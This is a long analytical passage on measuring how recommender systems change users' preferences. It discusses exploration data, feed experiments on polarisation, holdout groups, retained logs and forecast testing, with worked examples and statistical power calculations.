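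The experiment ran from 22 April to 8 May 2022. The researchers dropped everyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos, which left 27,285 users and 1,186,059 random insertions, an average of about 43 per user. However, 55 percent of users saw only 10 to 25. The dataset also has 322 million ordinary recommendations from about a month, or roughly 270 for every random one. For each video, it records 12 kinds of response, including likes, follows and viewing time.

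These data are good for measuring people's immediate reactions to videos the recommender might not have chosen for them. Each randomly inserted video was shown this way about 156 times on average, which is enough for a rough estimate of its overall appeal but not of its appeal to many different kinds of user. Because the insertions were random, researchers could also look for short after-effects, such as whether people watch more videos on the same subject later that day.

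But the data can't show what users would have come to like under a random recommender. Their feeds remained overwhelmingly personalised, the insertions lasted little more than two weeks, and nobody surveyed the users' attitudes. The random insertions also drew on only 7,583 of the 32 million videos in the full dataset, so they provide no randomised data on the rest.

The researchers limited the data further by keeping the probability of intervention secret for commercial reasons. The randomly inserted videos can still be compared with one another, because each was equally likely, but they can't be combined with ordinary videos using exact weights. The ten-video minimum also selects people by how much they used the app during the experiment, so it probably removes many light users and people who left early. Researchers trying to prevent manipulation would want to know why those people left.

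### Exploration's long-term value to a platform

Operators often find exploration hard to justify because its drawbacks appear before its benefits. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) report experiments on one of the largest short-video platforms, which serves billions of users. They note that ordinary A/B tests, which randomly give users one of two versions of a system, often show that exploration has no effect on engagement or reduces it.

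An ordinary A/B test can miss the benefit of exploration, partly because both versions usually learn from the same pool of data. Exploration traffic, typically 1 to 5 percent, is too small to change that pool much, and any improvement in the model benefits both groups. Su and colleagues therefore kept the data separate. They trained one ranking model only on logs from an exploring system and another only on logs from an ordinary one, each with 5 percent of traffic, then served both models without exploration. The model trained on exploration data predicted what users would like with less uncertainty and produced higher user satisfaction. Its advantage kept growing over three months.

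The experiment also split the videos between the two versions, so that a video discovered through one could not become popular in the other. Over three months, reserving some slots for new and little-watched videos increased the number of videos that later reached various popularity thresholds by about 50 percent. The gap between the versions also widened because creators responded by making more videos that found an audience. An experiment that reserves slots but leaves the supply of content unchanged would miss this response.

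When refitting, an operator could use the separate logs to fit one human-dynamics model to exploration data and another to ordinary data, then compare both models' forecasts with people's later preferences. Su and colleagues did not try this. Their satisfaction measure is a prediction based on survey responses, and it could rise because the recommender had learned people's tastes or because it had changed them. Their exploration also favoured videos for which the model's predictions were promising but uncertain, so it did not approximate the random baseline.

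### Feed experiments that measured attitudes

Some recent experiments did measure attitudes, and they randomised people instead of slots. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to reorder volunteers' X feeds. A language model identified posts expressing hostility towards political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. One experiment moved these posts down the feed, and another added more of them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned volunteers to the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, reliable news or content likely to appeal to both parties.

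| | Piccardi and colleagues | Stray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 1,256 | 9,386 |
| Setting | X, in a web browser | Facebook, Reddit and X, on desktop computers |
| Length | 3 days without changes, then 7 with them | Six months around the 2024 US election |
| Effect on attitudes | Warmth towards the other party rose 2.11 degrees with less hostile content and fell 2.48 with more | The gap in warmth between people's own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees |
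| Effect on use | No significant change in time spent | Minutes per day fell 0.37 on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose 0.32 on X |

Both studies use a scale from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 degrees (warm). The effects are small, and the shorter study's estimates are imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for reducing hostile content and from −4.79 to −0.17 degrees for increasing it.

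The longer study's full polarisation index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Detecting a difference this small 80 percent of the time with a single survey would take about 21,500 people per group. If people's answers before and after had a correlation of 0.9, adjusting for the earlier answers would reduce this to about 4,100. An operator who wanted separate estimates for many kinds of reader would need that many people per group for each kind.

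These results are a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from short experiments. If warmth kept rising by 2.11 degrees a week, it would rise by about 55 degrees in six months. The longer study found nothing close to that, though it tested different changes and measured a somewhat different outcome. Stray and colleagues think the effects they measured had levelled off, because industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm.

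The experiments measure the average effect of each new ranking relative to the platform's own ranking, whereas the 2022 objective uses a random baseline. They also can't show what would happen if everyone received the new ranking and creators adapted to it. An operator could still use such results to check a human-dynamics model. If the model predicted a 10-degree change from an intervention that produced a 1.5-degree change, it would need correcting, however well it predicted clicks.

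### The costs to the people in the experiment

Random content is usually less relevant, so showing it tends to reduce engagement. If a random slot produces 40 percent of the usual engagement, making 10 percent of slots random reduces total engagement by 6 percent, and making 1 percent random reduces it by 0.6 percent. Changes intended to benefit people can also make a feed less pleasant. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, an index of user experience fell by 0.038 standard deviations overall, and by 0.068 for the ranking that added news.

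A more serious drawback is that exploration may require showing people content because it might manipulate them. Piccardi and colleagues added about 11 hostile posts a day to some participants' feeds. These participants felt colder towards the other party, and they also reported 5.1 points more anger and 4.4 points more sadness on 100-point scales while using the feed. The emotional effect was not significant in the survey after the experiment, so it may have been short-lived.

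One defence of such experiments is that platforms already influence people without measuring it. Before the intervention, hostile posts made up about 10.6 percent of what the participants saw. Refusing to experiment would not have protected them from this content, and the results could help reduce it. This argument is weaker for a policy that has stopped showing suspect content, because exploration then shows people content they would not otherwise see.

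Withholding content is often a less harmful way to learn how it affects people. In this case, removing hostile posts changed people's feelings about as much as adding them did, so the operator could have found evidence of influence without adding any. But an operator can only withhold content that the policy still shows. Nobody sees travel stories any more, so withholding can't reveal that the human-dynamics model's unfavourable predictions about them were wrong.

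The studies also differed in consent. Participants in both attitude experiments agreed to take part and installed the extension themselves, whereas Gao and colleagues say the Kuaishou insertions took place "without user awareness". Even consenting participants usually don't know which change they will receive, since knowing could alter their answers. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, 74 percent noticed no effect on their experience of X.

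### Data that could help a manipulator

Exploration data can make manipulation easier to detect, but it can also make it more effective. An operator who learns that $b = 0.2$ in the linear example can calculate that pages with a partisanship of 0.77 will move an indifferent reader to a preference of 1.0 in ten steps. Without exploration, the operator could not calculate this reliably.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that, with the logs they describe, an operator can search through and test a billion policies using about as much data as 21 ordinary A/B tests. Their content-recommendation deployments increased click-through by 25 to 30 percent this way. Nothing in the paper suggests that these gains came from changing preferences, but the same search would find a policy that did so if the reward covered a long enough period. In a simulation, Jiang and colleagues found that a little exploration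 could speed up the drift in a person's interests.

An operator could use exploration logs to train the human-dynamics model but not the click predictor. This protects only partly, because the policy still trains against the human-dynamics model. The operator would also need to stop other teams from reusing the logs to increase engagement.

### Limiting the harm

The Kuaishou researchers explored only within a screened pool of videos, and a news app could similarly exclude graphic violence or medical misinformation. The exclusions shouldn't be based on the human-dynamics model, because exploration could then never correct its mistakes about the excluded content. People or a separately trained classifier could screen the pool instead, although the operator would still learn nothing about the excluded content.

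Reducing exploration noise makes each exposure milder but requires more exposures for the same precision. In the linear example, a standard error of 0.02 requires $N\sigma_e^2 = 25$, so cutting the noise $\sigma_e$ from 0.05 to 0.005 increases the number of observations $N$ from 10,000 to 1,000,000. Total harm then rises tenfold if the harm from each exposure is proportional to its size, and stays the same if it is proportional to the square of its size. Smaller exposures reduce total harm only if the harm from each one falls faster than the square of its size, for example because people recover easily from mild exposure. In that case, small exposures may also fail to reveal what large ones would do.

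**Stopping rules.** An operator can decide in advance to end an experiment if it appears to harm people. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft test of a changed mail button on msn.com. Users clicked the button at first but stopped once they learned that it had changed, and Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying them. Slow influence is harder to detect in time. With 500 people per group and a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the groups' average warmth has to differ by about 2.5 degrees before the difference is two standard errors from zero. By then the average person has already changed by that amount, and ending the experiment does not reverse the change. Frequent checks also produce more false alarms unless the stopping rule corrects for repeated checking.

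Exploration can also be run on opt-in panels. Volunteers can accept risks that an operator shouldn't impose on everyone, and outside researchers can recruit them without the platform's help. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to such experiments, which mainly rearrange posts that the platform has already selected. However, volunteers may respond differently from other users. In the study by Stray and colleagues, 17,095 people installed the extension and 9,386 met the conditions for analysis. Of those 9,386, 62 percent were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The extension also could not alter what participants saw on their phones. A human-dynamics model fitted to such a panel could be accurate for its members but wrong about people who would never install the extension.

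## How much do held-out users and held-out logs help?

An operator can keep some people or some data out of the loop. Three practices do this, and each addresses a different error.

| Practice | What the operator sets aside | Error it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout group | Randomly chosen people who stay on a fixed reference policy | A wrong estimate of the baseline, including influence mistaken for natural change |
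| Retained logs | Records from earlier policies, which join the new records in every refit | Loss of evidence about content and policies missing from the newest log |
| Reserved tests | Randomised logs that the operator never uses for fitting | A wrong model that passes tests on its own policy's log |

### Measuring the baseline with a holdout group

In the linear example, suppose the operator keeps a random group of readers on balanced pages. After ten steps, readers who started at 1 are still at 1.0 under the deployed policy, while those in the holdout group have fallen to 0.35. The holdout group's fall is the baseline shift, and the gap of 0.65 between the groups is the policy's effect. The operator can measure both without a model of how preferences change. An election during the experiment would affect both groups, so most of its effect would cancel out of the gap.

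Even with a holdout group, the operator has to measure preferences, either by survey or by inferring them from clicks. The group also gives only an average baseline, while the objective requires one for each reader. Adding the group's histories to the training data helps, because the human-dynamics model can then learn the baseline from people who experienced it.

The group must be large enough to reveal small shifts. With the usual 5 percent significance level, the smallest difference that a comparison will detect 80 percent of the time is about

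$$2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_h}+\frac{1}{n_d}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome, and $n_h$ and $n_d$ are the numbers of people in the holdout and deployed groups. With 10,000 people in the holdout group and 990,000 in the deployed group, this is 0.028 standard deviations. The deployed group hardly matters once it is much larger, but if it also had only 10,000 people, the figure would be 0.040.

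A smallest detectable difference of 0.028 standard deviations is slightly too large to detect the effect on polarisation that Stray and colleagues measured, which was 0.027. They received 16,823 responses to their first survey but only 3,739 to their last, or 22 percent as many. At that rate, a holdout group of 10,000 would give about 2,200 final answers, and the smallest detectable difference would rise to 0.06. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would bring it back to about 0.026 if the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.9. Otherwise, the operator would need to hold out about 45,000 people to get 10,000 final answers.

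Holding out 10,000 people takes 1 percent of the audience from an app with a million readers but 0.01 percent from one with 100 million, so large platforms can measure a baseline with a much smaller share of their readers.

### Separating changed people from a changed system

While the two groups receive different policies, their clicks differ partly because their pages differ. Hohnhold and colleagues on Google's search-ads team faced this problem when they studied *ads blindness* and *ads sightedness*, which are lasting falls and rises in people's tendency to interact with ads. Besides the daily comparison groups described earlier, they used a *post-period*, in which both groups received the same policy after several months on different ones. Any remaining difference in clicks then reflected the groups' earlier exposure. The researchers also made a similar comparison before the experiment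 to check that the groups had started out alike.

In ten studies of different ad policies, people's willingness to click moved towards a new equilibrium, quickly at first and then more slowly. People became more willing to click after seeing better ads and less willing after worse ones. The same learning rate fitted all ten curves reasonably well. The studies measured changes in behaviour towards ads, but the method would also work for changes in political or personal values.

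In the linear example, a post-period would put both groups on balanced pages after step ten. The gap between their preferences would shrink from 0.65 to 0.59 and then to 0.53. Each gap is 0.9 times the previous one, so the persistence $a$ is 0.9. However, the operator has to wait until the treatment ends, and the deployed group has to give up its usual feed for a while.

A post-period works only if the recommender treats both groups alike, as an experiment on a short-video platform illustrates. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign in which celebrities urged people to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the campaign's videos in the feeds of randomly chosen users. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign week, and total use by 2.18 percent. The increase persisted for weeks after the boost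 ended.

Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the recommender. It had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and had shown them too little celebrity content to reveal the error. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed these users more celebrity content. An analyst who assumed that the recommender was the same for both groups could have mistaken its update for a lasting change in people's tastes.

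A treatment's effects do not always last. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports that in a 2019 podcast experiment at Spotify, large effects on what people followed shrank quickly after the treatment ended, and some disappeared.

The two groups' data can also mix during the experiment. If one shared model trains on clicks from both, the holdout group's recommendations start to reflect what the deployed policy has learned. As a partial remedy, *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes weighting each training record by how likely it is to have come from one group or the other. A reference policy that picks at random avoids the problem because it doesn't learn from user data.

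### Holdout groups that ran for years

Platforms already run long holdouts, though usually to measure business results. In June 2016, Twitter began assigning 1 percent of accounts to a control group without a personalised feed and 4 percent to a treatment group with one. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021) report in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* that accounts kept their assignment for life and new accounts received theirs at creation.

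Facebook withheld ads from a random group of users in what Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) describe as a nine-year experiment in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. They surveyed 53,083 people with and without ads and found no significant difference in how much the two groups valued Facebook. The study wasn't about preference change, but an operator could similarly survey a long-running holdout group about its political attitudes.

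How long users are held out matters because early results can be misleading. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. In one experiment, Facebook removed several quality measures from some users' ranking. After a month, these users were more active by most metrics and saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. At the music service Pandora, some effects of changing the number of ads were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

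Most of the experts thought that such reversals of direction were rare, but their experience is mainly with engagement and may not carry over to preferences. A two-month holdout would also provide little evidence about a two-year forecast, even if it measured its own outcomes precisely. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that the rate at which people dismissed posts fell by 0.16 percent, with a margin of error of 0.07 points, in a two-month experiment with filters for out-of-date posts. The experiment did not measure whether anyone's interests had changed.

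### What a holdout group can miss

The AI policy may have changed held-out users' preferences before the holdout began. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among users who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching the algorithm off for users who already had it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

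Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was turned off, which is a likely reason. A holdout group of existing users would therefore have made the algorithm appear to have no influence, when its influence may have lasted. The comparison isn't perfect, because people who started on the chronological feed had chosen not to use the default and may respond differently.

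Assigning new accounts at creation, as Twitter did, avoids most of this problem for new users, but it can't show what existing users would have been like without the policy. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends holdouts of at least 12 months, with a new group each year. Changing the group spreads the burden of being held out across more users, but each new group starts with people whom last year's policy has already influenced. To measure long-run influence, an operator should also keep part of each old group in the holdout.

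Carroll and colleagues point out that any recommender has some influence on preferences. Few people would put up with random recommendations for a year, so an operator might use last year's recommender as the reference instead. Suppose that, in the linear example, last year's recommender recommended 0.4 times the reader's preference. The holdout group's preference would then fall only to $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$, and the measured effect of the new policy would be 0.18 instead of 0.65. The operator could still calculate the random baseline from the two groups' data, but only by assuming that the linear rule holds.

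A fixed policy can also deteriorate. The Knight-Georgetown Institute warns that the holdout group's experience will be artificially poor if a platform fails to retrain the models that predict basic relevance. But if the platform retrains them on new clicks, the reference policy is no longer completely fixed. The institute therefore wants an independent auditor to examine both groups' recommenders.

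Comparing users with a holdout group can understate the policy's effect because users influence each other. If the deployed policy shifts its own readers by 0.10 standard deviations and the holdout group picks up a shift of 0.04 from friends, the measured difference is only 0.06. Creators may also change what they publish, which affects both groups. Partly for these reasons, Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them.

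Holding out whole towns would reduce contact between groups but also reduce precision. If the 10,000 people come from 100 towns and differences between towns account for 5 percent of the variation in attitudes, the smallest detectable difference rises from about 0.03 to 0.07.

If a fifth of the holdout group drops out, and those who leave were 0.2 standard deviations below the group's average, the average of those who remain is 0.05 standard deviations higher although nobody has changed. This is larger than the shifts the group is supposed to detect. In the X experiment, people asked to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out than those allowed to keep theirs (22.7 against 20.9 percent). Only about 85 percent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time, which probably made the measured effects smaller. Operators can limit the bias from dropout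 by surveying people who have left and analysing everyone in the group they were originally assigned to.

### Keeping the old logs

Retaining logs is less burdensome than holding out users, since it withholds nothing from anyone. In the linear example, the log of a policy that recommends half of the reader's preference determines only that $a + 0.5b = 1.00$. If the operator later deploys a policy that recommends 0.6 times the preference, the new log determines that $a + 0.6b = 1.02$. Neither log alone is enough to separate persistence from influence, but subtracting the first equation from the second gives $0.1b = 0.02$, so the influence $b$ is 0.2 and the persistence $a$ is 0.9. An operator who had deleted the first log would have only one equation for two unknowns.

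This works only if people responded the same way in both periods. The table shows what happens if the true influence stays at 0.2 but persistence changes between the two logs, perhaps because an election began or ended.

| True persistence in the second period | Sum from the second log | Estimated $a$ | Estimated $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

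A fall of 0.02 in persistence makes the recommender appear to have no influence, and an equal rise doubles its apparent influence. The error in $b$ is ten times the change in persistence because the two policies differ by only 0.1. Sampling errors grow in the same way. Logs from very different policies are therefore much more useful than logs from many similar ones, but an operator who makes small adjustments each month will mostly have logs from similar policies.

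A third log offers a partial check. If $a$ and $b$ haven't changed, a policy that recommends 0.7 times the preference should give a sum of 1.04, and a different result would show that something has changed. But if persistence falls from 0.90 to 0.88 to 0.86 as the operator raises the multiplier from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.7, all three sums are 1.00. A model in which recommendations have no influence then fits all three logs perfectly, so the check misses the change in persistence.

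The operator might try to adjust for elections and seasons. Hohnhold and colleagues found this "basically impossible" for their ad experiments. Many things could have affected the results, it was hard to predict which would interact with the treatment, and the long-term effects were so small that the conclusions would have depended on the model's assumptions. Sigerson and colleagues cite a similar result from Pandora, where researchers compared a range of observational methods with a 21-month experiment. The methods often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign. A holdout group avoids the problem because it is measured at the same time as the deployed group, but it costs more.

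Old data are safest to reuse when what they describe stays the same. In the iterated RLHF experiment, pooling the judgements from every round helped, but the judge's standard never changed. Human responses do change, so an operator could give older records less weight. Giving them too little weight would lose the differences between policies that made the old logs useful.

### A theorem about anchored retraining

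A theorem from a different field supports the general idea of keeping a fixed reference. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse AI systems that search for discoveries, such as new mathematical proofs. The system generates candidates, a checker accepts some of them, and the system retrains on what the checker has accepted. Let $Q_t(x)$ be the probability of generating candidate $x$ in round $t$. In their model, retraining changes it as follows:

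$$Q_{t+1}(x) \;\propto\; \left[\,Q_t(x)\; B(x)^{\lambda}\; e^{\eta s_t(x)}\right]^{1/(1+\lambda)}$$

Here $s_t(x)$ is a score that favours accepted candidates, and $\eta$ sets its strength. $B$ is a fixed base distribution, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it anchors the system.

Without an anchor ($\lambda = 0$), early successes can keep the system from generating other candidates. If an accepted candidate's score advantage over an undiscovered one, multiplied by $\eta$, is 0.5 in every round, then after 20 rounds the undiscovered candidate's probability relative to the accepted one has fallen by a factor of about 22,000. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that the system may then never find the undiscovered candidate, even though it could have generated that candidate at first.

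An anchor limits how far the system can drift. If the system starts at the base distribution, every candidate's probability stays within a factor of $e^{\eta L/\lambda}$ of its base probability, where $L$ is the largest possible difference in scores. For $\eta L = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, each candidate keeps at least 37 percent of its base probability.

Avestimehr and colleagues mention replaying original data as one possible source of the base distribution, and retained logs are a natural parallel. Reference data played a similar role for the image generators that retrained on users' picks. But anchoring to this distribution preserves only what it already contains. Keeping every log won't provide a long, evenly mixed reading history if no earlier policy ever gave anyone one.

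The parallel is also weaker than it looks, because the theorem anchors the system's output, while retained logs anchor only the data used to fit the human-dynamics model. If that model still rates travel stories poorly, a decisive policy can stop showing them, and the old evidence will gradually go out of date. To get the theorem's protection, the operator would have to anchor the policy too, for example by guaranteeing every kind of story a minimum share of places.

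### Reserving random data for tests

An operator can use random data to find a model's errors without ever fitting a model to it. In the earlier example of A and B articles, the model that ignored the slate matched the correct one until the pages held equal numbers of each, when it predicted 90 percent and the correct model predicted 50 percent. A hundred clicks on such pages would be enough to decide between them, since the standard error is only 5 percentage points. If the logged probabilities are unequal, the operator can correct for this with inverse-propensity weights.

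Training on the random pages would improve the model, so it makes sense to use most of them for fitting and reserve the rest for testing. The reserved pages also have to be replaced regularly, because clicks from two years ago test whether the model describes readers as they were then.

Random pages scattered through a personalised feed can reveal errors in the model's predictions of immediate responses, but not of slow changes. To check its predictions of slow changes, the operator can combine a holdout group with a forecast. Carroll and colleagues propose forecasting a policy's effect on preferences before deployment, to decide whether to deploy it. If the operator also records that forecast, it can be used to test the model.

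Suppose the human-dynamics model predicts that a new policy will move readers' attitudes by 0.01 standard deviations over six months, relative to the holdout group. Before deployment, the operator writes down this figure, the survey questions and date, and the size of error that would count as a failure. Six months later, both groups answer the survey. If the difference turns out to be 0.06 with a standard error of 0.01, the forecast is off by five standard errors, and the model has missed part of the policy's effect on attitudes.

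This test needs the holdout group. In the linear example, the model with no influence makes exactly correct predictions for readers on the deployed policy, so only the holdout group's fall to 0.35 would show that the model is wrong.

Monthly refits complicate the comparison because readers will have received several policies by the sixth month, but the forecast was for only one. To test the forecast, the operator could keep another random group on a frozen copy of the new policy until the test ends and compare it with the holdout group. Comparing everyone else with the holdout group measures the loop's total effect.

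If a forecast fails, the operator would need more detailed experiments to find out which content caused the error. A forecast can also succeed because the model's errors cancel out, for example if it exaggerates the influence of crime stories and misses that of political ones. Separate forecasts for different groups of readers and kinds of content would catch more of these errors but would need more people.

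### Wearing out a test

A reserved log gradually stops being independent if the operator keeps using it to choose between models. Suppose 20 candidate models are equally good and their test scores differ only by independent sampling errors. The best score will be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average. If the operator then revises the winning model and tests it on the same log again, the model may come to fit the quirks of that log. Collecting fresh random data for each important decision would solve this. A safeguard that needs less new data is to let an outside auditor hold the log and tell the operator only whether a model passed.

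Recorded forecasts stay useful for longer because every deployment produces new outcomes, but they accumulate slowly. With six-month tests, an operator gets two results a year from each frozen policy. Hohnhold and colleagues had the same difficulty at Google, where each long-term study supplied only one data point. They warn that when several studies test similar changes, as some of theirs did, ordinary cross-validation (repeatedly fitting a model to part of the data and testing it on the rest) can seriously overstate accuracy. Ten correct forecasts for nearly identical news policies would likewise be weak evidence about a very different policy.

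The record may also be too favourable. According to Sigerson and colleagues, teams usually end experiments early if the effects are very large, whether good or bad. Stopping a harmful policy early is right for its readers, but it leaves the operator with few long-term results for harmful policies, whose effects are the most important for the model to predict.
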